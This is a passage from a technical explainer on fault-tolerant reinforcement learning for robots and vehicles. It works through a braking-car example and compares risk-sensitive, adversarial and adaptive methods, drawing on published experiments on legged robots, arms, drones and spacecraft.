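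The main step of the proof shows that the update brings any two different tables of estimates closer together when γ is below 1. If their entries differ by at most D, their maxima in any state also differ by at most D, and so do their minima. A weighted average of the maximum and minimum therefore differs by at most D, and the update multiplies this difference by γ. Repeating the update leads to the same table from any starting point. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state.

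The 2019 paper proves a similar result for the version based on Expected Sarsa, as long as the exploration rate stays fixed. It leaves open whether that version also converges at a fixed κ when the exploration rate decays to zero.

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which replace the table in almost every real controller. Strictly, the contraction argument doesn't cover the paper's own experiments either, because they used γ = 1. Convergence to the best policy for κ = 0.1 is also of little use if the hardware fails half the time.

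In the new experiments on the cliff, the κ methods did better than Q-learning and Sarsa after 100,000 training episodes, and at least as well as Expected Sarsa, including in runs where 10% of the actions were random. When Klima and colleagues trained without attacks and tested with them, the κ methods' results on the cliff barely differed from those of Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, because the cliff has few different safe paths. The results differed clearly in a larger puddle world with a wider choice of moves.

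In that world, Q(κ) with κ = 0.001 found a path the same length as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. As in the cruise-control example, the safe and risky policies have the same expected return in fault-free training, but even a tiny fault probability makes the safe policy's return higher.

### Random faults in a simulator

Q(κ) doesn't transfer easily to a walking robot. Joint torques are continuous, so the minimum can't be taken over a short list of actions, and a weak motor tends to stay weak, whereas the experiments with Q(κ) drew each loss of control afresh. The usual approach in robotics is to draw a random fault at the start of each simulated episode and use an ordinary algorithm such as PPO to maximise the average reward over all the draws. This average weights each fault by how often the simulator produces it. The approach is a form of domain randomisation, which varies the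 properties of a simulator so that the policy will also work outside it.

In 2021, Okamoto and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated robot, drawing the strength k of one leg uniformly between 0 and 1.5 (values above 1 make the leg stronger than normal). The policy did worse than one trained without any faults, both on a healthy robot and on one with a leg at 0 to 50% strength.

Training with a curriculum, a planned order of difficulty, did work. Training started with a dead leg (k = 0), and k rose by 0.01 whenever the average reward passed a threshold. The resulting policy earned the most reward and walked the furthest, both with and without damage. Going from easy to hard, the usual order in curriculum learning, did worse.

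Okamoto and colleagues' explanation is that practice with a dead leg at the end of training damages the robot's ability to walk. They tested this by keeping k between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, so the robot never experienced a dead or nearly dead leg. Every randomised method then earned more reward, even in tests that went down to k = 0. So the faults that a policy will meet are not necessarily the best ones to train on. Expected reward determines which policy is best for a given mixture of faults, but not whether a training algorithm will find it.

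A policy can earn a high average reward by being cautious in the wrong way. One policy that Okamoto and colleagues trained on a fixed schedule from hard to easy earned more reward than the policy trained without faults, but walked a shorter distance. The reward included a point for every step in which the robot wasn't falling, so a robot that barely moves can score quite well. They had already changed the reward because the original version gave that point even to a robot lying on the ground.

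More recent results are better, though the gains from training with random faults alone are often modest. Zhang and colleagues trained one set of policies without faults, another with randomly weakened joints, and a third with the same faults and an estimate of each joint's condition. They tested all three with weakened joints. The table gives the average reward per episode for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot (Go2) and a two-legged robot (Cassie), and the success rate for a robot arm that stacks cubes.

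| Task | No faults in training | Random faults | Random faults and an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with random faults alone improved performance on ten of the eleven tasks in the study. Performance on the other task, stacking cubes, fell by 1.1 points, which may just be noise with three training runs. The gains were small, probably because a policy without information about the fault has to use one compromise for all faults, even if averaging over them finds the best one. For example, a strong push from the left leg is correct only if the right leg is weak.

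Training with actuator faults may make a policy follow speed commands less accurately on a healthy robot. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) trained four types of neural network to control a four-legged robot with either healthy or degraded actuators, then tested each policy in the opposite condition. Policies trained with healthy actuators survived 57 to 70% of their tests, while those trained with degraded actuators survived all of theirs. But the policies trained with degraded actuators followed the commanded speed with an error of about 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for three of the four healthy-trained networks, even though those were tested on the degraded robot. A cautious gait could explain the larger error, although falls in the degraded tests may complicate the comparison.

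The method has also been tested on heavy hardware. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes experiments on a 68-kilogram four-legged robot in which a joint suddenly loses all torque. The policy infers the fault from a history of measurements, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training with random faults.

None of these training distributions reflects how often faults actually occur. In Okamoto and colleagues' uniform draw, practically every episode has a leg of abnormal strength. Exaggerating the fault rate is useful because, if a fault occurs in one episode out of a thousand, training at the true rate provides almost no practice with it. But a policy trained with a fault in every second episode learns the balance of speed and margin that suits a robot that is faulty half the time.

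A designer can simulate faults more often than they occur, without biasing the training objective, by weighting the episodes. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the simulator produces the fault in 1 episode out of 10, each faulty episode gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 and each healthy one a weight of 0.999/0.9 ≈ 1.11. The weighted average then equals the average at the true rate. The weights are correct only if the true rate is known.

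### Rare disasters and the average

A policy that maximizes average reward can still allow disasters if they are rare enough. The best policy in the braking example crashes in 5.8% of attempts. In the puddle experiments with an attack probability of 0.001, Q(κ) collected the most reward but stepped into puddles more often than some of the methods it beat, because the extra moves needed to avoid them would have reduced its expected reward more than the puddles did.

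Much of this objection is about the size of the crash penalty. A penalty of 1,000 equals that for only twenty steps of early braking, which is far too low for a collision. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the same calculation has the car start braking with eleven steps left, and the probability of a crash falls to about 1 in 53,000. Averaging can therefore produce as cautious a policy as anyone wants if the penalty is large enough. However, people may disagree about the penalty for a death or refuse to set one, and a learner has to run tens of thousands of episodes to encounter a single crash.

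A designer can instead limit the probability of harm directly. Xu and colleagues treat limits on devastating costs as a separate goal from robustness. For the car, the designer might ask for the lowest-cost start with at most a 5% probability of a crash. Starting with five steps gives a 5.8% probability, so the car starts with six and crashes in 1.7% of attempts. With a limit of 1%, it starts with seven.

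A learner can enforce such a limit by adjusting the penalty for a crash during training, raising it when the crash rate is above 5% and lowering it when the rate is below. In this example the policy moves from five steps to six when the penalty passes 1,221, and from six to seven at 4,069. So a designer who sets the limit at 5% and insists on a single starting point is acting as if the penalty were somewhere between those two numbers. The limit still implies a penalty for harm, but many people will find "at most 5%" easier to defend than "1,221".

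The limit must also specify the period it applies to, because a 1.7% risk of a crash per stop becomes an 82% risk of at least one crash in a hundred stops. The limit treats every violation equally, whether it is a gentle bump or a collision at full speed.

A tail-risk objective accounts for severity. The best-known one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. If the car starts with five steps left, crashes make up 5.8 percentage points of that 10%, and ordinary stops make up the other 4.2. The average is 100 + 1,000 × 0.058/0.10, or about 679.

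| Steps left at the start | Probability of a crash | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 158 | 679 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 167 | 320 |
| 7 | 0.47% | 205 | 247 |
| 8 | 0.12% | 251 | 262 |

By this measure, the car should start with seven steps left. Its average cost is then 47 higher than the lowest-cost policy's, and it crashes about one-twelfth as often. If we count only the worst 5%, it should start with eight steps left. But the learner now bases its decisions on a small fraction of its experience, so it needs more episodes to reach the same accuracy.

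Both objectives still rely on the fault probability being 0.2 and the failures being independent. They change how much weight a crash gets, but they can't correct a wrong estimate of how often the brake fails.

In this example, a car that minimises its worst possible cost waits until only three steps are left before it starts braking. Any number of commands can fail in a row, so the car can crash no matter when it starts braking, and braking early only adds to the worst-case cost.

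## Training against the worst fault

Weighting faults by their probability requires estimating that probability, and there is seldom enough data to do so for a rare fault. If a brake carries out a thousand commands without a failure, its true failure probability per command could still be 0.3%, because a brake that bad would pass the same test about one time in twenty. An engineer would need about three million commands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million, and the result might not hold after a change of supplier or a cold winter.

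A designer may also reject average performance as the training goal if one explosion would end the business, because saving a little time on all the other days would not make up for it. Such a designer may prefer a guarantee that no accident will happen as long as the faults stay within stated limits.

The max-min objective provides this kind of guarantee. For a fault that affects individual commands, it reads:

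V(s) = max over a, min over w in W(a), of [r(s, w) + γV(E(s, w))]

W(a) is the set of actions that the actuator might deliver when the command is a, and E(s, w) is the state that follows when it delivers w in state s. The controller picks the command, and an imaginary adversary then picks the delivered action that leaves the controller worst off. The formula contains no fault probability, so the designer has to supply W(a) instead, and the resulting policy depends almost entirely on that choice.

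### A limit on the number of faults

The car needs three steps of working brakes to stop. The penalty is 1,000 for a crash and 50 for each step of early braking. If any number of brake commands may fail, no starting point guarantees that the car stops in time. If at most b commands may fail during one stop, the car should start braking with 3 + b steps left, because at least three of those commands will work. It risks a crash if it starts later, and starting earlier adds to the penalty without making the stop any safer.

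To compute this, the designer adds the number of failures still possible, y, to the state:

V(s, y) = max over a of min{ r(s, a) + γV(E(s, a), y), r(s, n) + γV(E(s, n), y − 1) }

Here n means coasting, and the second option is available only while y is above zero. If the car still needs m effective steps, it can guarantee a stop only if at least m + y steps remain.

The guarantee adds a penalty of 50b to every stop, whether or not the brake ever fails. When b is above 20, this exceeds the penalty for a crash, so the max-min policy again starts with three steps left and crashes in the worst case. A designer who considers crashes unacceptable has to raise the crash penalty or forbid such policies.

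Choosing b is also hard without any idea of the fault probability. The last two columns of the table give the chance that more than b of the 3 + b commands fail, for two possible fault probabilities.

| b | Steps left at the start | Cost if nothing fails | Chance of a crash at p = 0.05 | Chance of a crash at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 14% | 49% |
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 1.4% | 18% |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
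| 3 | 6 | 150 | 0.009% | 1.7% |

A budget of two failures therefore gives a good guarantee for one brake and a poor one for another. The designer needs some reason to believe that three failures in one stop are very unlikely, but does not need the exact probability.

The budget also has to suit the length of the manoeuvre. The cruise-control car needs eighty successful braking commands, so a budget of two would be far too small if one command in ten fails. The policy that brakes at 50 metres can tolerate about 22 failures whenever they occur, and the policy that waits two seconds can tolerate two. An adversary would use all its failures at the start, when the gap is closing fastest. Nine failures there use up 7.2 metres of the gap, compared with about 3.6 metres for nine scattered at random.

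### An adversary that takes over the action

A count of faults suits a single stop better than a robot that walks for hours. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, limit the adversary with one number instead, α, between 0 and 1. They define two versions of the problem. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the adversary sometimes replaces the controller's action a with its own action ā:

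u′ = ā with probability α, otherwise u′ = a

In the noisy action-robust MDP, the adversary alters every action a little:

u′ = (1 − α)a + αā

The probabilistic version is closely related to Q(κ).

Neither version covers every actuator fault. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1 and α is 0.1. When the controller commands full output, the noisy adversary can reduce it only to 0.8, so it can't reproduce a motor that has lost half its force. The probabilistic adversary can impose any output, even full reverse, but only on about one command in ten, so it can't reproduce a motor that has failed permanently. Tessler and colleagues had other disturbances in mind, comparing the probabilistic version to someone suddenly pushing the robot and the noisy version to a robot that is heavier or lighter than expected.

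The two versions can also require different kinds of policy. The probabilistic version always has an optimal deterministic policy, and it makes no difference whether the controller or the adversary commits first. In the noisy version, the controller may have to act at random. For example, a robot may have to swerve around a post, where −1 is fully left, 1 is fully right and the reward is the distance from the centre line. With α = 0.5, an adversary that knows the robot will swerve right can push equally hard to the left, and the robot hits the post. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its side, no single push cancels both choices, and its average clearance is 0.5. Randomness helps here only because the adversary can anticipate a predictable command. A worn gearbox can't anticipate commands, so a policy that randomises for this reason is guarding against a fault that hardware doesn't have.

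The algorithm solves the probabilistic version exactly by alternating between two steps. It finds the best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the actions that hurt this policy most. Tessler and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the error in the values to at most 1 − η + γη times its previous size. The proof does not cover the noisy version or neural networks.

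For neural networks they built AR-DDPG, an extension of DDPG, which is a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate Q. AR-DDPG adds a third network for the adversary. In the probabilistic version, the critic learns to predict

r + γ[(1 − α)Q(s′, μ(s′)) + αQ(s′, μ̄(s′))]

where μ is the actor and μ̄ the adversary. Training adjusts the actor to raise Q and the adversary to lower it. This removes one of the obstacles to using Q(κ) on a robot, because a trained network takes the place of a minimum over a short list of actions.

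Tessler and colleagues tested AR-DDPG on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They tuned it on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 with five training runs per configuration. Values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best for the probabilistic version, while the noisy version reacted erratically to small changes in the settings. They then used the chosen settings on other robots and tested the policies with altered masses and with some commands replaced by random actions. Both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most tasks, even when nothing disturbed the robot.

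Training with an adversary could beat DDPG on a fault-free robot only because DDPG had not found the best policy for that robot. The adversary helped it to learn, apparently by making the robot try new things. On Hopper, the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without the random exploration that DDPG normally needs. A better ordinary algorithm might have achieved the same gain.

The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole on a moving cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this happened either because the settings came from a different robot or because the adversary was so strong that the controller could not learn to balance the pole at all. If the second explanation is right, the problem resembles that of the car whose brake may fail any number of times. There is no good policy to learn if the adversary wins whatever the controller does.

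Six years later, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) still uses these two formulations as its reference point and describes robustness to altered actions as less explored than other kinds.

### Losing an actuator at the worst moment

Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic adversary may take over for one step and give control back at the next, so modelling a permanent fault requires a different game. Mguni (2019) provides one in *Cutting Your Losses*. The robot starts with a full set of actions, A. The adversary watches the state and chooses one moment to disable some of the actuators. From then on, the robot can use only a smaller set of actions, Â.

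The controller therefore needs one policy for before the loss and another for after it. Let G(s) be the expected sum of rewards from state s when the robot has only Â and uses it as well as possible. The value before the loss is:

J(s) = min{ max over a in A of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)], G(s) }

The first term is the value if the game continues for one more step with every actuator working, and the second is the value if the loss happens now. The adversary takes the lower of the two. Its best strategy is to trigger the loss the first time G(s) is no higher than the value of the game.

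Suppose the braking car has a main brake and a spare that is half as strong. The spare alone needs six steps to stop the car. If the car starts with five steps left, the adversary disables the main brake at once and the car crashes. If it starts with six, it stops in time no matter when the main brake fails, with a penalty of 150. Unlike the budget for dropped commands, this approach works for a permanent fault, but only because the car has a spare brake.

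Mguni proves that the value of the game doesn't depend on which player commits first. He also proves that repeatedly applying the value equation as an update rule leads to the same answer from any starting point. The proof uses the same contraction argument as the proof for Q(κ).

Another theorem covers learning from simulated experience when the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. It shows that the weights converge and that the resulting policies fall short of the value of the game by at most 2/[(1 − γ)√(1 − γ²)] times the error of the best approximation the features allow. This factor is about 46 for γ = 0.9 and about 1,400 for γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak unless the features fit very well. The learner also needs the value of G(s) in the states it visits, so someone must first solve the problem of controlling the damaged robot. The paper contains no experiments.

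When the fault is a loss of actuators, the adversary gains nothing by waiting. A robot with all its actuators can always imitate a damaged one, so a later loss is never worse for it than an immediate one. J(s) therefore equals G(s) in every state. Substituting G for J on the right-hand side of the equation confirms this. The first term is then at least G(s), because the robot chooses from A instead of Â, so the minimum is G(s).

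The robot's worst-case value is therefore the same as if it had been broken from the beginning. A policy that never uses the vulnerable actuators has the same worst-case value as one that uses them well until they fail. The timing of the fault matters if the failure itself does damage, which Mguni's general game allows because G can be any bounded penalty, or if the adversary is penalized for each fault.

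### Choosing which joints to break

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary choose where the fault occurs rather than when. They trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees and a four-legged robot to walk to a target. A damaged joint stuck at a random angle, ignored all commands, and had a sensor that always read zero.

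Training alternates between practice and search. The policy practises with one set of damaged joints for a number of episodes. The search then damages each joint in turn and keeps the one that lowers performance most. It adds the joint that does most harm in combination with those already selected, and repeats this step up to a chosen maximum number of joints. The policy practises with the resulting set in the next round. For two of the hand's nine joints, the search takes 17 tests (nine, then eight), compared with 36 for every pair.

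This greedy search can miss the worst pair. If two joints can compensate for each other, losing either one alone does little harm, so the search may pass over both even though losing them together would be disastrous. Yang and colleagues accept this because they use the adversary only to find damage that is hard enough to be useful for training. Their stated objective is average performance over all the kinds of damage.

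The policy receives a list showing which joints are damaged, both in training and in use, so it can learn a different behaviour for each case instead of one cautious compromise. When Yang and colleagues withheld the list, training did not produce a successful policy. They assume that a separate diagnostic system will supply the list on a real robot. The next section covers policies that infer the damage themselves.

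The new policy was trained only in simulation and then tested on a real hand, with ten attempts for each pair of damaged joints. It worked for most pairs, while an ordinary policy trained on a healthy hand mostly failed. In a separate test with random noise added to every command, the new policy succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts and the ordinary one in 3.

However, the ordinary policy couldn't turn the real valve even with every joint intact, so much of its poor performance on the real hand came from the difference between simulator and reality. The new policy also did better in the simulator, which suggests that it had learned to handle damage. The comparison doesn't show how much the adversary contributed, because the new policy, unlike the ordinary one, was both trained with damage and given information about which joints were broken. Randomly chosen damage might have worked equally well.

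The designers also had to limit the adversary. They excluded angles at which a stuck joint made the task impossible, and they tested the hand with at most two damaged joints because some combinations of three leave it unable to turn the valve.

### What the caution costs

Critics of worst-case training usually complain that it makes a controller too cautious. In the braking example, suppose the designer knows only that the fault probability is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. The worst case is 0.5, for which the car should start braking with nine steps left. If the true probability is 0.1, starting that early has an average cost of 300, compared with 102 for the best start, at four steps left. If the brake never fails, the cost is still 300 per stop, and the early start has no benefit.

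The loss is harder to judge from experiments. Tessler and colleagues compared their robust policies with a baseline that had not reached its best performance, so their results on undisturbed robots probably understate how much worst-case training reduces performance.

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, attribute the caution to adversaries that are active at every step. Their method trains teams of controllers while a component called the Switcher decides at each step whether one member should malfunction, and which one. The faulty member then acts either at random or as harmfully as possible. The Switcher incurs a penalty c for each malfunction, so it learns to cause one only where the damage is greater than c. As c approaches zero, the Switcher can cause malfunctions at every step, and the caution returns.

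This charge makes the timing of a fault matter, unlike the timing of actuator loss in Mguni's earlier game. In a simulated road network, the Switcher caused most of its malfunctions at intersections and where cars enter or leave. Random faults would mostly occur on empty stretches of road, where a policy learns little from them. Mguni and colleagues found that in a pursuit game, a team trained with random malfunctions did worse than one trained against the Switcher.

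They tested the method with two standard algorithms for training teams, QMIX and VDN. In the road network, the average return under faults rose from −54.2 to −48.2 with QMIX and from −40.1 to −24.9 with VDN. The largest relative gain, 117%, came from a small battle in the video game StarCraft, where the return rose from 2.57 to 5.57. The baseline's standard deviation over three training runs in that battle was 3.14, more than its average, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The adversary also slowed learning in one case, QMIX in the road network, where the total return over training was 42% lower than without it. All these returns come from teams with malfunctions, so they don't measure how much the training lowers a healthy team's return.

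Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that the right value of c is not obvious. As an alternative, they set a fixed budget of malfunctions and add the number remaining to the state, as in the braking example. However, their budget covers all of training, whereas b limits the failures in a single stop. Their budget controls how many malfunctions the team practises with, but it doesn't directly guarantee how many faults the trained team can survive.

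Another way to reduce caution is to average over the worst share of the possible models instead of preparing for the single worst one. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes methods that do this. For the car with five possible fault probabilities, treated as equally likely, averaging over the worst two gives a start with eight steps left instead of nine. Averaging over all five gives seven. The designer can choose any degree of caution in between, but has to decide how likely each model is, which worst-case design was meant to avoid.

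*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) seeks to improve performance under milder faults while keeping the full worst-case guarantee. Several policies can perform equally well against the worst fault but differ when faults are milder. A best-effort policy is one of these that also performs as well as possible under less hostile conditions. The paper proves that such a policy always exists and gives an algorithm that takes only slightly longer than the standard one, provided that the adversary's choices in different states are independent.

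This would break the tie in Mguni's game in favour of a robot that uses its vulnerable actuators while they work. It wouldn't let the car with a budget of b failures start braking any later, because only one braking point is best in the worst case.

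## Detecting the fault and adapting to it

Caution adds a penalty on every run, including those in which nothing breaks. In the braking example, braking two steps early adds a penalty of 100 per stop. If the brake fails once in ten thousand stops, that adds up to 1,000,000 per fault. Even if the extra steps always prevent the crash, they are worthwhile only if the penalty for a crash is larger than that. For a rare fault, it may be better to brake at the normal time while the brake works and change the behaviour when it breaks.

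Marquis and Farhood point out that training a single policy to handle every fault can also make it overly conservative, because training on different faults pushes the same network weights in opposing directions.

The actuator rarely reports its own condition, so the controller has to work it out from the way the system moves.

### From command and response to an estimate

A fault appears as a gap between the commanded motion and the observed motion. Take a brake that delivers an unknown fraction k of its force. At step i the controller commands u_i, between 0 and 1, and measures a deceleration y_i, on a scale where a healthy brake at full command gives 1:

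y_i = k·u_i + noise

The value of k that best fits a series of such pairs is

k̂ = Σ u_i·y_i / Σ u_i²

and its typical error is σ/√(Σ u_i²), where σ is the typical error of one measurement.

Suppose σ is 0.5. After one full braking command, the estimate is typically off by 0.5, which is too large an error to tell a healthy brake from one that has lost half its force. After sixteen commands, the typical error is 0.125. If the controller treats any estimate below 0.75 as a fault, it mistakes a healthy brake for a half-strength one about 2.3% of the time, and makes the opposite mistake equally often.

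A walking robot has no such simple formula, because the motion of each joint also depends on the other joints, the load and the ground. Recent studies therefore train a neural network to make the estimate. This works because the designer injects the faults into the simulator and so knows the right answer at every step.

*FT-WBC* uses this method for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The estimator receives the last five observations of the lower body, which include joint positions, joint velocities and previous commands. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimator's output for each leg joint and the true label, which is 1 for a faulty joint and 0 for a healthy one. During the first 3,000 training rounds, the leg policy receives the true labels, because the early estimates would disrupt the policy's learning. After that it receives the estimates, because the true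 labels are not available on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues train their estimator in a similar way, but their labels give the remaining strength of each joint, so the output distinguishes a weak joint from a dead one.

In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a teacher network and a student network. The teacher receives the true physical properties of a simulated drone and compresses them into eight numbers, which the policy uses as it learns to fly. The student then learns to reproduce those numbers from the last second of motion and commands, and replaces the teacher when the controller is deployed. The eight numbers have no fixed meaning, so an engineer can't read the fault from them.

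A network can also learn without labels. Khoshnazar and colleagues train one to predict how far each joint of a robot arm, and the hand at its end, will actually move. The arm's own measurements a moment later provide the correct answer. To predict the motion of a locked joint, the network must use evidence from the last sixteen steps that the joint isn't responding.

Some controllers change their own weights in response to the tracking error, without first estimating the fault. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, disturb each layer of a trained network in simulation to find the one that affects tracking most. During operation, they update only that layer, in the direction that reduces the tracking error. They prove that the error eventually stays within a bound, provided that every actuator keeps some of its effect, and that an estimate of the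 fault tightens the bound. They test the method on a spacecraft that turns itself with four spinning wheels. The proof doesn't cover a wheel that has failed completely, and the designer still has to check that the system never reaches an unsafe state before the error settles within the bound.

### How much the estimate helps

The fairest test compares two policies that both trained with faults, only one of which receives an estimate of the fault. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in the simulations described earlier, and the estimate improved results on all eleven tasks. Their estimate has a separate value for each joint. When they replaced these values with one number for the robot's overall health, performance fell to 82% of the full method's.

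The improvement doesn't extend to every fault. The full method beat a policy trained without faults in 94% of the fault combinations on the four-legged robot, but in only 84% on the two-legged Cassie and 82% on the arm. The simulated faults vary in severity, but in most tests a joint's strength stays fixed for the whole episode. The paper leaves joints that weaken over time, and tests on real robots, to future work.

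In *FT-WBC*, the leg policy uses the estimate to change the robot's gait, and a second module uses it to limit how far the body leans. The limit is necessary because the walking robot has an arm. It leans to reach distant objects and may lean onto the broken leg. The table gives the share of simulated trials in which the robot stayed upright, averaged over faults in six joints. "Weak" means the joint kept a tenth of its strength.

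| Controller | Weak joint | Dead joint |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller without fault handling | about 38% | 29% |
| No estimate for the leg policy | 68% | 53% |
| Estimate, but no limit on leaning | 90% | 70% |
| Full method | 92% | 81% |

Giving the legs the estimate accounts for most of the gain over the second row. The limit on leaning adds about ten points when the joint is dead and hardly anything when it is weak. With one weak hip joint, the robot could reach slightly more of its surroundings without the limit. So caution after a diagnosis can also be unnecessary if the fault is mild.

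The quadcopter study is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues keep a hand-designed flight controller and let the learned policy add a correction of at most 20% of that controller's command. The cap limits the harm from a wrong estimate, but it also limits what the policy can repair. In their simulations, one motor loses 10% to 20% of its speed. Thrust grows with the square of the speed, so a motor at 80% speed delivers only 64% of its thrust. Restoring a 30% loss of thrust requires raising the motor's speed command by about 20% (a factor of 1/√0.7), which is right at the cap. The most severe fault requires a 25% increase, so the hand-designed controller must supply part of it. The study excludes complete motor failure.

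The drone held its position in 95% of 100 simulated flights, compared with 53% for the ordinary controller alone. The student network was a transformer, which can relate any moment in the last second to any other. With an older type of network as the student, success fell only to 86%, even though the error in reproducing the teacher's eight numbers was about fifty times as large. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the learned correction and not from estimating those numbers accurately. The study doesn't test a policy with the same correction and no estimate, which would settle this.

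### Faults that never occurred in training

An estimator trained on labelled faults may fail on a fault that the designer didn't simulate. Khoshnazar and colleagues tested this by locking four joints of a seven-joint arm in training and a different joint in the test. The arm's main controller is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training leaves this model unchanged, and a small policy adds a correction of at most 0.1 to each command, on a scale from −1 to 1.

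The central idea is to interpret every joint's history with one network, using the same weights. A pattern learned on one joint, such as "commanded to move but didn't", then applies to all the others. A second input gives the arm's current geometry, which lets the policy infer how a stalled joint affects the hand. The table gives success rates over 28 simulated tasks.

| Controller | Healthy arm | Joints locked in training | Joint never locked in training |
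|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Correction without history | 90.6% | 68.4% | 39.4% |
| Correction, one network for the whole arm | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| Correction, shared network for each joint | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

With the new joint locked, a correction without history raises success by about 15 points, and using history with the shared network adds another 20. The healthy arm loses only 0.6 points, which is good evidence that a controller can adapt to faults and still perform almost as well when there are none. There is still a trade-off between the two conditions. When healthy runs made up 38% of the training updates instead of 10%, success with a healthy arm rose to 92.3%, while success with the new joint locked fell to 46.4%.

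The shared network also did better than the whole-arm network when the new joint had extra friction, which, like a lock, makes the joint move less than commanded. It did slightly worse when the joint lost part of its strength (62.3% against 64.1%) and clearly worse when the joint had a restricted range (48.2% against 54.7%). A joint with a restricted range behaves normally until it reaches its limit, so the history contains no sign of the fault before then.

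On a real arm, with software holding one joint at a fixed angle, the shared network succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the whole-arm network in 13. When the held joint was one that had never been locked in training, the shared network succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the whole-arm network in 4, but that is too few trials to tell which is better.

*FT-WBC* reports 180 trials in which a real robot had to pick up an object and place it on a table. The robot stayed upright in 164 trials and completed the task in 139. Sixty of the trials used a locked joint, although training had included only weakened joints. In those 60, the robot stayed upright in 50 and completed the task in 39. The hardware trials had no comparison controller, so they show that the method works outside the simulator but not how much the estimate contributes to its success.

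A controller whose sensors measure the fault directly still needs a way to use the measurement. On a simulated aircraft, Marquis and Farhood compared adding the measurement to the policy's inputs with using it to adjust the policy's internal weights. The second method worked better when the position of a jammed control surface changed during the flight, a case that training hadn't included.

### Showing the fault only to the critic

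Castan and Olivarez-Mendez give the fault information to the critic, a part of the learning system that doesn't run on the robot. In PPO, the critic predicts the total reward that the actor (the policy) will collect from the current state. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable if it leads to less.

A hidden fault makes the critic's predictions misleading. Suppose the robot usually collects a reward of 100 when healthy and 20 with four faulty thrusters, and that both cases are equally common. A critic that can't tell them apart predicts 60. If the actor handles a faulty robot unusually well and collects 30, training treats the result as 30 worse than expected and discourages the actions that produced it. If the actor handles a healthy robot clumsily and collects 90, training treats the result as 30 better than expected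 and encourages those actions. A critic that receives the true state of the thrusters predicts 20 for the faulty robot and 100 for the healthy one, so training correctly treats the first result as 10 better than expected and the second as 10 worse.

This change greatly improved results on the simulated floating robot. With four faulty thrusters, a policy with a memory that practised with faults succeeded in 4.0% of episodes with an ordinary critic and 70.2% with the informed critic. This resolves the earlier doubt about whether practice with faults or the informed critic was responsible, because the policy rarely succeeded in this task with practice alone.

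A policy without memory still reached 66.4% with the informed critic. It can't infer the fault from past motion, so it probably works as a fixed feedback rule that pushes the robot back when it drifts, whichever thruster is faulty. This is passive fault tolerance, even though the training used detailed fault information. In principle, an informed critic reduces the noise in training without changing which policy is best, so longer training with an ordinary critic might narrow the gap. The result comes from a single simulated task.

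Knowing the fault during operation still helps when the damage is severe. With four weak thrusters, the policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes, compared with 98.8% for a policy that received the true fault at every step. With four dead thrusters, the success rates were 52.2% and 80.1%.

### The time budget

Whether adaptation can replace caution depends on time. At some point after a fault, no command can prevent the unsafe state any more. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) gives a precise version of this idea. It defines a state as safe if, even under the worst fault, a collision-free path leads from it to states where the spacecraft can stay indefinitely. Adaptation works only if

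time to detect + time to adapt < time until the unsafe state is unavoidable

In the quadcopter flights that Kim and colleagues show, the ordinary controller becomes unstable when one motor loses 30% of its thrust, and the drone crashes after about seven seconds. The student network uses one second of history, or thirty commands, so one second after the fault its history contains only motion with the faulty motor, and up to six seconds remain before the crash. The time available for recovery is shorter, because a drone tumbling steeply near the ground can't be saved, but one second is probably a small part of it. The policy also corrects the motors at every step, without waiting for the history to fill. The drone's largest position error averaged 0.55 metres with the fault and 0.49 without it, so the drone strayed little further before the correction took effect.

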